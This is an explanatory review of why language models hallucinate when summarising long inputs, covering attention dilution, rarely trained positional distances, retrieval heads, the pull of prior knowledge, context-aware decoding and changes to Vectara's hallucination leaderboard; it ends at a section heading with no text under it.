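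Some recent models are much better at finding things in very long inputs. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on a test in which a model must find and reproduce one of eight similar items in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to a million, a drop of 3.7 points. The score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 17.7 points between the same ranges, from 91.5% to 73.8%.

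Tasks that require a model to combine more facts still show a larger drop. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of connections between points and answers questions about the network they form. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens on the part that requires following connections step by step, and 79.4 at a million. On a simpler part, where the model must find the points that lead directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

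These scores don't measure how often a model fabricates. GPT-6 Astra could find every item present in the input and still invent an absent one, as Roig's comparison of GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B shows for older models. OpenAI also reports an error rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination test, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't break these figures down by input length.

### What answers to questions can show about summaries

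A question makes a model address a particular point, even one the source doesn't cover. In an open-ended summary, the model can choose its own points and leave out anything uncertain. A 10% fabrication rate on trap questions therefore doesn't mean that 10% of the statements in a summary will be invented.

The rate is more relevant when a summary has to follow a template. Suppose a hospital wants every summary of a patient's file to list 20 items, including allergies and past operations, and a particular file lacks three of them. If a model invents each missing item independently with a probability of 7%, roughly GLM 4.6's fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. At 70%, roughly its rate at 200,000 tokens, the chance is 97%. The absent subtopics that Belem and colleagues gave their models are similar, since the instructions require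 information that the source doesn't contain.

Some of Roig's other questions require a model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, accuracy on these questions fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, while accuracy on questions about a single document fell only from 93% to 82%. Summarising a long report also requires combining facts, so length may cause more errors in a summary's general statements than in its individual details. But some of the extra errors on Roig's questions may come from the larger number of documents to count or compare, which would make the questions harder for a person too.

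An answer key can give full marks to a reply that adds invented details to the right fact, as the scoring rule in *Lost in the Middle* can, so a checker would have to read the whole reply to find them. Surrounding a short report with unrelated text, as suggested earlier, would keep that work manageable. If researchers asked for a summary that follows a template, and the report lacked some of the template's items, they would also know in advance which items have no answer.

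## How attention to the source changes as the input grows

Question-answering tests show that many models handle long inputs worse, but they don't show why. Researchers have proposed three causes inside the model. Attention may spread over too many tokens, training may give the model too little exposure to distant tokens, or the few components that copy from the input may fail.

### How attention gets diluted

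When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism compares a list of numbers called the query with a similar list, the key, for each earlier token. Each comparison gives a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to s_N into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N))

The mechanism uses these weights to average the content of the tokens.

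Suppose a model is about to write the year in which the bridge opens. The token "2028" in the source scores 8 points above all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + N − 1), where e⁸ is about 2,981:

| Tokens in the input (N) | Weight with a gap of 8 | Gap needed for a weight of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |

To hold the weight at w, the gap has to be ln((N − 1) × w / (1 − w)), so it must grow by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in input length. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that a gap of this size is always enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Measured weights can follow the formula closely. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a simple version of it explained 91% to 94% of the variation in attention to a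 token one, two or three places back as the input grew.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a standard model with a finite vocabulary has a fixed maximum gap between its highest and lowest attention scores. The model therefore can't avoid dilution by letting its scores grow without limit, and with enough tokens, every attention weight must shrink towards zero.

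The proof doesn't establish how many tokens are needed for dilution. When two Gemma models processed about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 points in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can have a weight above about 7%. But each layer of a model has many attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism that work in parallel, and the largest gap in any head of the smaller model was 14.8. A head with that gap could give one token among a million over 70% of the weight if all the others had the lowest score. So the proof shows that dilution must happen eventually, but not that it happens in every head at the lengths people use.

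Veličković and colleagues also trained a tiny model with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. A real language model has many heads and layers that can compensate for one another, so its accuracy may not fall as steeply.

### A few strong competitors

The table assumes that all the other tokens compete equally, but a few similar passages can matter more than thousands of irrelevant ones. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives an example with one relevant passage that scores 9 and 100 others. If the others all score 1, the relevant passage gets 97% of the weight. If ten of them score 8 because they are about the same subject, its weight falls to 21%. If all 100 score 8, it falls to 3%, so the first ten cause most of the drop.

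The experiments show the same pattern. They gave models questions with up to 128,000 tokens of text and varied the share of passages that were on the right subject but did not contain the answer. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy had occurred by the time these passages made up a tenth of the filler. An annual report has many such passages, since a passage about last year's profit looks much like one about this year's.

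A longer input is also more likely to contain an irrelevant passage with a very high attention score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) points out that the highest score among irrelevant passages rises with the number of such passages. If that score exceeds the relevant passage's score, the model attends most to the wrong passage.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five small models could find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in neutral and competing text of the same length. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When sentences of the same form replaced the neutral text, its accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

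Nearly all the measured harm came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Even a careful reader could not tell from the text which code was right and would have to guess. Without such a conflict, the models were right at least 97% of the time, although Liu could measure this only up to 2,048 tokens because every longer text contained a conflict. The result is therefore better evidence about sources that contradict themselves than about long sources in general.

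The experiment also links attention to errors. Across 126,473 trials, the attention weight on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop in the right answer's likelihood, depending on the model. Input length explained only 2% to 8%. In texts without a conflict, attention explained no more than 10%. Liu acknowledges that this evidence is correlational, because the experiment did not change the attention weights directly.

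### Making attention sharper

If dilution causes errors, making attention sharper should reduce them. One method multiplies all the scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Suppose the model in the first table was trained on inputs of 1,000 tokens and now reads 100,000. Multiplying its scores by ln 100,000 / ln 1,000, or 1.67, widens the gap from 8 points to 13.3 and raises the weight of "2028" from 3% to 86%. Some Qwen models use such a multiplier.

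Researchers disagree about the best multiplier. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which all tokens are about equally similar, and finds that the multiplier should grow in proportion to log N. If it is too small, each token averages over all the others, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right growth rate depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top. In the paper's tests, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted long texts best when the multiplier grew roughly as the square of log N or slightly faster. In a small GPT model that learned its own multiplier, the growth was closer to the square root of log N.

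Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, provide the most direct test of dilution because they changed only the sharpness of attention in a trained model. The model had 345 million parameters and had trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, it picked the right one of several planted facts only 4% of the time. To sharpen attention, they enlarged the query vectors at positions beyond the training length, by at most 14% at 32,000 tokens, and accuracy rose to 97%. At 128,000 tokens, it rose from 0% to 48%. On a harder task, which required following a chain of variables, accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose only from 5% to 18%.

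This is strong evidence that dilution can stop a model from finding facts. But the model was very small, the inputs were longer than any it had trained on, and the tests did not include summaries.

Sharper attention doesn't help if it is on the wrong text. Some models use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a limited number of blocks of text. Hu and colleagues compared two designs with a fixed limit, and in both, attention stayed about equally concentrated as the input grew. At 64,000 tokens, the design that could still find the facts ranked the block with the evidence first in at least one layer 95.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the design that couldn't. Similarly, sharpening attention in Veličković and colleagues' tiny model raised its accuracy by less than four points at any size, partly because the largest item did not always have the highest score.

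### Distances that are rare in training

The second proposed cause is that models get little training on long distances between tokens. Most models represent a token's position by its distance from the token that attends to it, and they learn how to use each distance during training. In a text of L tokens, a distance of i occurs L − i times. If L is 2,048, a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 occurs once. Even if every training text filled the context window, only a quarter of the token pairs would be at least half a window apart, and about 6% would be at least three-quarters apart.

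Real training texts are often shorter, so long distances are rarer still. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, found that these shares were below 20% and 5% in SlimPajama, a widely used collection of training text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which how often a position occurs limits how much training can change the attention there.

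To test the idea, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters each, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They regularly measured the longest text in which each model could find at least two of four planted numbers. Both models reached 1,280 tokens after they had seen that distance about 100 billion times, although the model with the larger window needed less training text. This is a correlation in only two models, but it fits the explanation well.

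They then tested the explanation by changing how trained models count distance, replacing the rare long distances with shorter, more familiar ones. In a text of nine tokens, for example, the distances from the last token normally run from 8 down to 0. The method first changes these to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, then adds a small amount to the first six so that the nearest tokens still count as nearest. Without retraining, this raised the average score of seven models on the test with four planted numbers from 67.8% to 85.7%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 66.0% to 95.2% with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

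Inputs longer than the training length contain distances between tokens that never occurred in training. One model in the study by Hu and colleagues found a single planted fact every time at 8,000 tokens, its training length, and never at 16,000. A method called YaRN, which rescales the distances, raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens to 99%. But YaRN also sharpens attention, so this result doesn't show whether the failure came from the new distances or from attention being spread too thinly.

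More training on short texts can make the problem worse. Another of their models had to infer token positions because it had no built-in information about them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. The researchers suspect it learned patterns that hold only within the training length.

Unfamiliar positions may also explain why performance fell in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* when the padding was masked from the models. Liu masked neutral text in the same way and found that Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered the secret code only about half the time at 32,000 tokens, compared with at least 96% when the text was visible. Masking leaves a long empty gap between positions, which never occurs in training. Tests with masked padding may therefore exaggerate how much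 length harms performance in ordinary use.

However, this doesn't explain the harm from visible padding. In Liu's own test with multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of the same length lowered it only to 57.5%.

### The heads that copy from the input

The third explanation concerns a small number of attention heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy tokens from the input. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked the model a question about that sentence and recorded what each head attended to as the model answered. They counted a copy when the token a head attended to most was in the hidden sentence and the model wrote that token next. They called a head a retrieval head if it copied at least 10% of the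 hidden sentence on average. In the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models they tested, 3% to 6% of the heads met this standard.

The researchers then switched off the retrieval heads. According to one hidden sentence, the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. In general, models left out details at first, and fabrication became common as the researchers switched off more retrieval heads. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did much less harm.

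This is interventional evidence that losing access to the source can cause hallucination, and it is more direct than any evidence for the other two causes. It doesn't show that long inputs deactivate retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues found that when an intact model hallucinated, its retrieval heads were wholly or partly inactive and mostly attended to the first token of the input instead of the hidden sentence. That is a correlation, and they did not test whether it happens more often as inputs grow.

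Later work supports the importance of these heads but suggests that other heads matter too. In *HeadMem* (2026), switching off 16 such heads lowered a Llama model's score from 82.5 to 54.4 on a test with 32,000 tokens of input, and switching off 64 lowered it to 7.1. Switching off 64 random heads also lowered the score, to a median of 48.2. The test had only 20 examples.

The heads in *HeadMem* worked by matching words in the question to words in the text, and they missed evidence that shared no words with the question. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises the related problem that searching for heads that copy text may miss heads that the model uses to paraphrase. Both limits matter for summaries, which often rephrase the source and rarely answer a specific question.

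### What happened to summaries

A few studies included summaries when they tested ways to improve a model's use of long inputs. Besides the method of An and colleagues, the table includes one from Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*. They had a model answer ordinary requests with and without its retrieval heads, then trained it to prefer the answers it gave with them. As a check, they repeated the training with other heads switched off instead. All the results are for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens:

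| Change to the model | Retrieval task | Score on retrieval task | Score on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar distances, Llama 3.1 8B | Looking up a value | 42.0 → 83.0 | 26.0 → 28.2 |
| Familiar distances, Llama 3.1 70B | Looking up a value | 2.2 → 76.1 | 26.9 → 27.6 |
| Training with retrieval heads off, Llama 3.1 8B | Ranking passages | 13.7 → 18.2 | 27.8 → 33.5 |
| Training with other heads off, Llama 3.1 8B | Ranking passages | 13.7 → 11.4 | 27.8 → 34.6 |

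Changing the distances greatly improved retrieval but hardly affected summaries. Training did improve summaries, but switching off other heads worked slightly better than switching off retrieval heads, so the gain probably had little to do with retrieval.

Bansal and colleagues tried to counter dilution by briefly training the part of the model that produces queries on each input before the model answered. On questions about long dialogues, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 30.8 to 43.6. Scores on summaries rose less, by about as much as when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers suggest that the difficulty with summaries lies more in writing them than in finding the material.

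None of these summary scores measures unsupported statements, so a method could reduce hallucination without raising the score much, or raise the score by making summaries more complete. This work does not test whether any of the three causes increases hallucination in summaries.

Weaker attention explains missing material more directly than invented material. If a passage gets 3% of an attention head's weight, it supplies only 3% of the mixture that the head passes on. If a similar passage gets most of the weight, the model may copy the wrong date or name from it, which would usually be a contradiction. Otherwise the model lacks the information, and it invents something only if it writes about the subject anyway, as in the answer about the Golden Gate Bridge. A summary can leave the subject out, which fits Belem and colleagues' finding that extra documents mainly led to more omissions.

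## How prior knowledge enters a summary when evidence is weak

A model that fails to use a passage may still write about the passage's subject. It has to produce each token even when the source doesn't determine which one, and pretraining has taught it which tokens are likely in similar texts. When the source has little effect on the choice, the model tends to write something typical of those texts.

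Suppose a 100-page annual report states only once, on page 70, that revenue rose by 2%. The summary so far ends with "Revenue rose by", so almost any natural continuation is a number. These invented probabilities allow only three candidates, to keep the example simple:

| Next figure | Model misses page 70 | Model uses it weakly | Model uses it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the report's figure) | 10% | 31% | 90% |
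| 5% (typical for such companies) | 50% | 38% | 6% |
| 8% | 40% | 31% | 4% |

The weak evidence from page 70 triples the probability of the right figure, but 5% is still the most likely. A model that always picks the most likely token writes 5%, and a reader has no reason to doubt such an ordinary figure. The model could have avoided the error by leaving revenue out or by writing that it "rose slightly", but once it has written "rose by", it can hardly avoid giving a number.

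The summary's growth figure of 5% is a contradiction because the report gives 2%, even though the 5% came from prior knowledge. If the report had given no growth figure, the same 5% would be invented content. The two labels describe how a statement relates to the source, not what caused it.

### Measuring the influence of the source

One way to find out whether a word came from the source is to remove the source and see how likely the model still is to write that word. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, call the difference context influence. For a token y that the model has written, it is:

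context influence = | log p(y | source) − log p(y | no source) |

In both cases the model also sees the instructions and everything it has written so far. The influence on a whole response is the sum of the influences on its tokens. In the example, the influence on "2%" is about 2.2 if the model uses page 70 fully. If the model uses the page weakly and writes "5%", the influence is about 0.3.

To find out how much a response could reveal about a private document, the researchers had five models with 1.3 to 9 billion parameters summarise news articles and answer medical questions from research abstracts. Each response was at most 50 tokens long.

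To test the effect of input length, the study gave OPT-1.3B only the opening of each text. With 32 tokens or fewer, the source had much less influence, and the model had to rely on prior knowledge. The source's influence rose until the opening reached 256 tokens, then levelled off. If this test used the medical abstracts, as the comparison of model sizes did, the levelling off may mean little, because most abstracts are only a few hundred words long and would have ended soon after 256 tokens. No text in the study was longer than 2,048 tokens, so the results can't show what happens with a 100-page report.

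The source's influence also fell as the response grew. It was highest for the first ten tokens, after which the model could rely more on prior knowledge and its own earlier words. This fits with *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, which reports that the ends of summaries are less faithful, although those summaries were much longer. But low influence is often harmless. For example, once a model has written "Boris" in an article about British politics, it can write "Johnson" without relying on the source.

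A model may also have learned the source's contents in training. GPT-Neo 1.3B was trained on medical abstracts of this kind, while OPT-1.3B was not. Removing the abstract changed GPT-Neo's answers less: the abstract's average influence was 38.8, against 45.7 for OPT. Yet FactKB, a detector, rated GPT-Neo's answers more faithful, at 52 out of 100 against 37. Prior knowledge harms faithfulness only when it differs from the source or goes beyond it.

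For all five models, the source influenced news summaries 1.3 to 2 times as much as it influenced medical answers. Prior knowledge may therefore enter summaries less than results about question answering suggest.

### How much of an answer comes from prior knowledge

Question answering provides the most direct evidence on how the share of prior knowledge in an answer changes with input length. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) split 200 Wikipedia articles into atomic sentences and gave nine models between two and 50 sentences from an article. The instruction was "With this information, tell me about", followed by the topic. An entailment-based detector then checked each sentence of the answer against the supplied text, and the researchers attributed every unsupported sentence to prior knowledge. For example, GPT-4o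 received four sentences about the engines and seating of the Boeing 717 and added that the plane holds up to 117 passengers.

The table shows the share of each answer that the supplied text did not support:

| Model | 10 sentences | 20 sentences | 30 sentences | 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52% | 33% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
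| Phi-3 | 76% | 63% | 58% | 51% |
| Average of all nine | 44% | 36% | 33% | 33% |

On average, the share of unsupported sentences fell as the text grew and then levelled off. Longer texts also led to longer answers, so GPT-4o, whose share stayed between 31% and 33%, added more unsupported sentences in total. When the researchers checked the added sentences against Wikipedia, more of them were true when the models had more text, though most of the improvement came within the first ten sentences. In a summary, even the true additions would count as hallucinations.

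This does not mean that a third of a typical summary is invented, because the instruction allowed the models to add prior knowledge. When Tao and colleagues told them to use only the supplied text, they added very little. The models had also probably been trained on text about these topics. The university protests of April 2024 were probably too recent for that. On this topic, some models added facts when given two sentences, but they added little when given 50.

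The method also can't separate additions from misreadings. If a model misreads a date in the text, the detector finds no support for the wrong date and counts the error as prior knowledge. The longest inputs had only 50 short sentences, so the results don't cover lengths at which a model might lose track of the evidence.

When given 25 sentences or more, GPT-4o drew mainly on the first quarter of the text. The sentences stayed in the order of the article, so the cause could be that Wikipedia articles put the most important facts first. A follow-up, *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), reports the same pattern in English, Spanish and Danish. It also finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, use the supplied text less than other models. Ordinary models also tended to use it less when told to reason step by step.

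### Reducing the weight of prior knowledge

If prior knowledge causes errors, reducing its weight should make summaries more faithful. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method called context-aware decoding, which needs no further training. For each token, the model calculates the probabilities twice, with and without the source, and combines them:

new probabilities = softmax[ (1 + α) log p(y | source) − α log p(y | no source) ]

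The first term is the model's ordinary prediction, with extra weight. The second is its prediction from prior knowledge alone, and subtracting it lowers the score of words that were likely even without the source. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the formula gives the ordinary probabilities. The researchers recommend 0.5 for summaries. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. To get the prediction without a source, *PrefixNLI* keeps the instruction to summarise and replaces the document with the words "Text omitted" in brackets.

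In the revenue example with weak evidence, an α of 0.5 raises the probability that the model writes 2%, the correct figure, from 31% to 47% and lowers the probability that it writes 5% from 38% to 29%, so the correct figure becomes the most likely. But if the model has missed page 70 completely, the two predictions are the same and the method changes nothing. If the model has mistaken last year's growth of 8% for this year's, the method makes 8% more likely, because that figure also came from the source.

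Shi and colleagues tested eight models on news summaries, and FactKB gave all of them higher scores with the method. These are the results for the largest model of each family:

| Model | CNN and Daily Mail articles | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 |
| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 → 77.5 | 42.2 → 63.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 |

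In one case, an article reported the death of an Irish actor named Lally. The ordinary summary gave his first name as Pat and his age as 82, but neither detail was in the article. With context-aware decoding, the summary mentioned only his death in hospital and the television series that had made him famous.

The gains were smallest for FLAN-T5, the only model family in the test that had been trained to follow instructions. Flemings and colleagues later applied an equivalent adjustment to Llama 3 8B. On news summaries, it raised the base model's FactKB score from 85.6 to 87.9, but the instruction-trained version's score fell from 98.3 to 98.0. Chatbots are also trained this way, so they may gain little from the method on short articles.

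Some of the gains may also come from copying. With the adjustment, the basic Llama model copied at least half of the tokens from the article in 429 of every 1,000 responses, up from 285. Copied text is usually faithful and easily passes a detector, but a summary that is mostly copied may be less useful.

The method would add little computation for long sources, because its second calculation leaves the source out. A formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives an increase of about 1% for a 50,000-token source with a 50-token instruction and a 500-token summary. But the method requires the model's full list of probabilities, which the makers of closed models usually don't provide. Researchers are still developing variants, including *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), which is meant to keep the method from making good outputs worse,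 and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### Outdated facts in summaries

Prior knowledge is easiest to recognise when it is out of date. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) had PEGASUS summarise news articles from 2020 to 2022, all written after its training data ended. They chose articles about politicians whose offices had changed. The summary of a 2021 article about President Joe Biden called him Vice President. Another article named Boris Johnson and described a prime minister's response to the coronavirus, but the summary attributed the response to "Prime Minister David Cameron".

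Human annotators found outdated information in about 40% of the summaries of BBC articles but only 4% of those of CNN articles. These percentages appear to cover only the 108 BBC and 127 CNN articles on which two annotators agreed. The difference probably comes from the summarisation examples used to train each version of PEGASUS. The BBC introductions often contain facts that are missing from the articles, as Maynez and colleagues had found, so the version trained on them learned to add facts that were not in the article. A model with no pretraining made outdated statements about as often, in 33% of the BBC summaries, so many of the old facts must have come from the BBC examples.

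The study used ordinary news articles, which often contained the correct name or office. If training has made a model rely on prior knowledge, that knowledge can therefore override even a short source. The study is strong evidence that prior knowledge causes hallucinations, but it provides no evidence that input length does.

### Models with some of their weights removed

*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* studies models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero so that it runs faster. Pruning probably destroys some of the model's knowledge, so if prior knowledge causes hallucinations, a pruned model might produce fewer.

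The researchers removed half of the weights and asked annotators to compare the original and pruned models' summaries of 100 news articles. For Llama-2 7B, the original's summary had more hallucinations in 31 cases and the pruned model's in 14, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 12 and 10, too close to show a difference. Automatic detectors scored the pruned version better in nearly every comparison, across five models and five collections.

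Pruned models also shared more of their wording with the source, and the researchers suggest that losing prior knowledge forces a model to rely on the source text. They did not measure what knowledge the models had lost, so pruning may instead have made them worse at rephrasing. Copying also doesn't explain the whole pattern, because overlap with the source and the measured risk of hallucination both fell as the researchers removed up to 30% of the weights from the Llama-2 models.

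Despite the improvement, the pruned Llama-2 7B repeated itself more than the original. Annotators judged that it had left out more of the important information in 18 cases, and that the original had done so in only five.

### Misreadings and added facts

Other evidence suggests that capable models seldom add facts to summaries of short articles. *HALoGEN* examined 100 hallucinated statements in news summaries by ten of the better models in the test, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. In 83, the model got something in the article wrong, often a name or an action, and in the other 17 it added a fact from outside. Maynez and colleagues found almost the reverse in 2020, when most hallucinated content was invented.

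One weak model, OLMo 7B, accounted for 11 of the 17 added facts. In a separate sample of 50 hallucinations by OLMo, 46% were added facts. If that rate also held in the main sample, OLMo produced about 24 of the 100 statements, and added facts made up only about 8% of the errors by the other nine models.

OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could search it for the source of the model's additions. Nearly a third of these additions supplied a date or other detail about time. For each added fact they could trace, the researchers read ten relevant training documents and found no support for it. Ten documents per fact is a small sample, but the result suggests that the model was producing plausible details, like the 5% in the revenue example, rather than recalling particular facts.

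Prior knowledge may also have contributed to some of the errors in the 83%. An annotator could reasonably count "Vice President Joe Biden" as a misprocessed detail because it conflicts with an article about President Biden, even though the old title came from training. The same goes for a typical growth figure that replaces the real one. The share of errors that involve prior knowledge could therefore be well above 17%.

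### Does length push summaries towards invention?

Longer inputs would cause more invention only if they weakened the evidence for a statement and the model made the statement anyway. Attention dilution could weaken the evidence, and the outdated titles show that models sometimes make weakly supported statements, though the sources in those cases were short. But in the studies by Tao and colleagues and Flemings and colleagues, adding text at first made the models rely less on prior knowledge, then made little difference. Any increase in invention would have to begin at lengths that neither study tested.

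If most errors are misreadings, longer inputs may do more harm by adding similar passages that a model can confuse than by making it rely on prior knowledge. If longer inputs only doubled the number of added facts, the total number of errors in *HALoGEN*'s sample would rise by just 17%. But its sources were news articles, in which a model rarely loses track of a fact, so added facts could make up a larger share of the errors in summaries of long reports.

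No published study appears to have measured this split at several input lengths. *HALoGEN* does not divide its results by length, and Belem and colleagues sorted errors by type only for sets of two documents. Koh and colleagues come closest, with human labels for seven kinds of error at three input limits, but training on truncated documents had taught their models to write about pages missing from their input.

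Context influence could help with such a study because it offers evidence about an error's cause as well as its label. Researchers could surround a report with increasing amounts of unrelated text, as suggested earlier, and have people mark the wrong words in an open model's summaries. If removing the source hardly changes a wrong word's probability, the word probably came from prior knowledge or the summary's earlier text. If the word becomes much less likely, the model probably misread something in the source. Comparing how many errors fall into each group at each input length would show whether longer inputs lead mainly to invention or to misreading.

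## Results from leaderboards and systems in use

Companies that test language models and hospitals that use them also publish hallucination rates. Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements. In late 2025 it replaced its short test documents with a collection that includes much longer articles, and the rates of several leading models rose sharply. But Vectara changed so much else in the test that the rise is weak evidence that longer inputs cause more hallucination.

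### Vectara's leaderboard before and after its redesign

A model summarises each text, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives the summary a score from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries, not statements, that score below 0.5.

In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Vectara excluded 169 that at least one model had refused to summarise and calculated hallucination rates from the other 831. The new collection has 7,731 articles, which range from 50 to 24,000 words according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a May 2026 directory entry about the project. The longest are about 32,000 tokens.

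| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Mostly news | Ten fields, including law, medicine and finance |
| Instructions | Summarise the core information concisely, using only the passage | The same, but also do not infer, and stay under 20% of the passage's length |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 (as of May 2026) |
| Texts behind each model's rate | The same 831 for every model | All those the model agreed to summarise |
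| Access to the texts | Public | Private |

Here are the rates of five models on both versions:

| Model | Old version, August 2025 | New version, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning, 4.9% with minimal | Over 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later release) | Over 10% |

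Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new leaderboard, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6%. Flash-Lite's rise of 0.4 points could be due to chance, since its old rate came from about 24 faulty summaries. If longer articles harmed all models equally, its rate should have risen as much as the other models' rates.

The four models with rates above 10% are all reasoning models, so the new test may be harder for them. This would fit the finding in *Lost-in-the-Later* that reasoning models use the supplied text less. On the old leaderboard, however, GPT-5 did much better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

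### Other possible reasons for the rise

Vectara chose harder texts as well as longer ones. Its example of an easy text is a journalist's account of having panic attacks, while its hard example, from a processor manual, explains how the signals on 16 pins determine the way a device starts up. The manual extract is slightly shorter, but a summariser could easily mix up the pins. Vectara classed about half of the articles as highly complex, and the models consistently did worse on those.

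The limit on summary length, 20% of the source, could also create a length effect. It allows 10 words for the shortest articles and 4,800 for the longest. Because Vectara counts faulty summaries, its rates could rise with article length even if the error rate per statement stayed the same. Models may write much less than the limit allows, which would make the effect smaller. HHEM also scores the whole summary at once, so it may fail to detect one bad sentence in a long summary.

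The old texts were public, so developers could have tuned their models to them, and some of the very low old rates may understate how often the models hallucinated. If the stricter instructions had any effect, they should have reduced hallucination, so they probably didn't cause the rise. Changing the detector can move the rates in either direction.

Another leaderboard shows how much the choice of test matters. Tamber and colleagues rank models on summaries, question answering and descriptions of data using FaithJudge, the method that gives a judge human-annotated examples. Their material includes FaithBench's short passages. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 12.5% for o3-mini with high reasoning, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. On Vectara's old leaderboard, the same models had rates of 0.8%, 2.0% and 4.0%. These differences are about as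 large as the rises after the redesign, and long articles are unlikely to explain them.

Vectara divided the articles in the new collection into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles. The detector and instructions were the same for every group, so a change in either can't explain the trend. But longer articles allow longer summaries, and they may also be more complex or harder for the detector to check. Vectara reports the effects of length and complexity separately, so its results don't show whether models hallucinate more on a long article than on a short one of the same complexity.

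Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. High hallucination rates on the leaderboard help to sell a correction tool, and one of Vectara's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the old version with a rate of 0.9%. The results may still be correct, but outsiders can't repeat the new test without the private articles.

### Galileo's test of three input lengths

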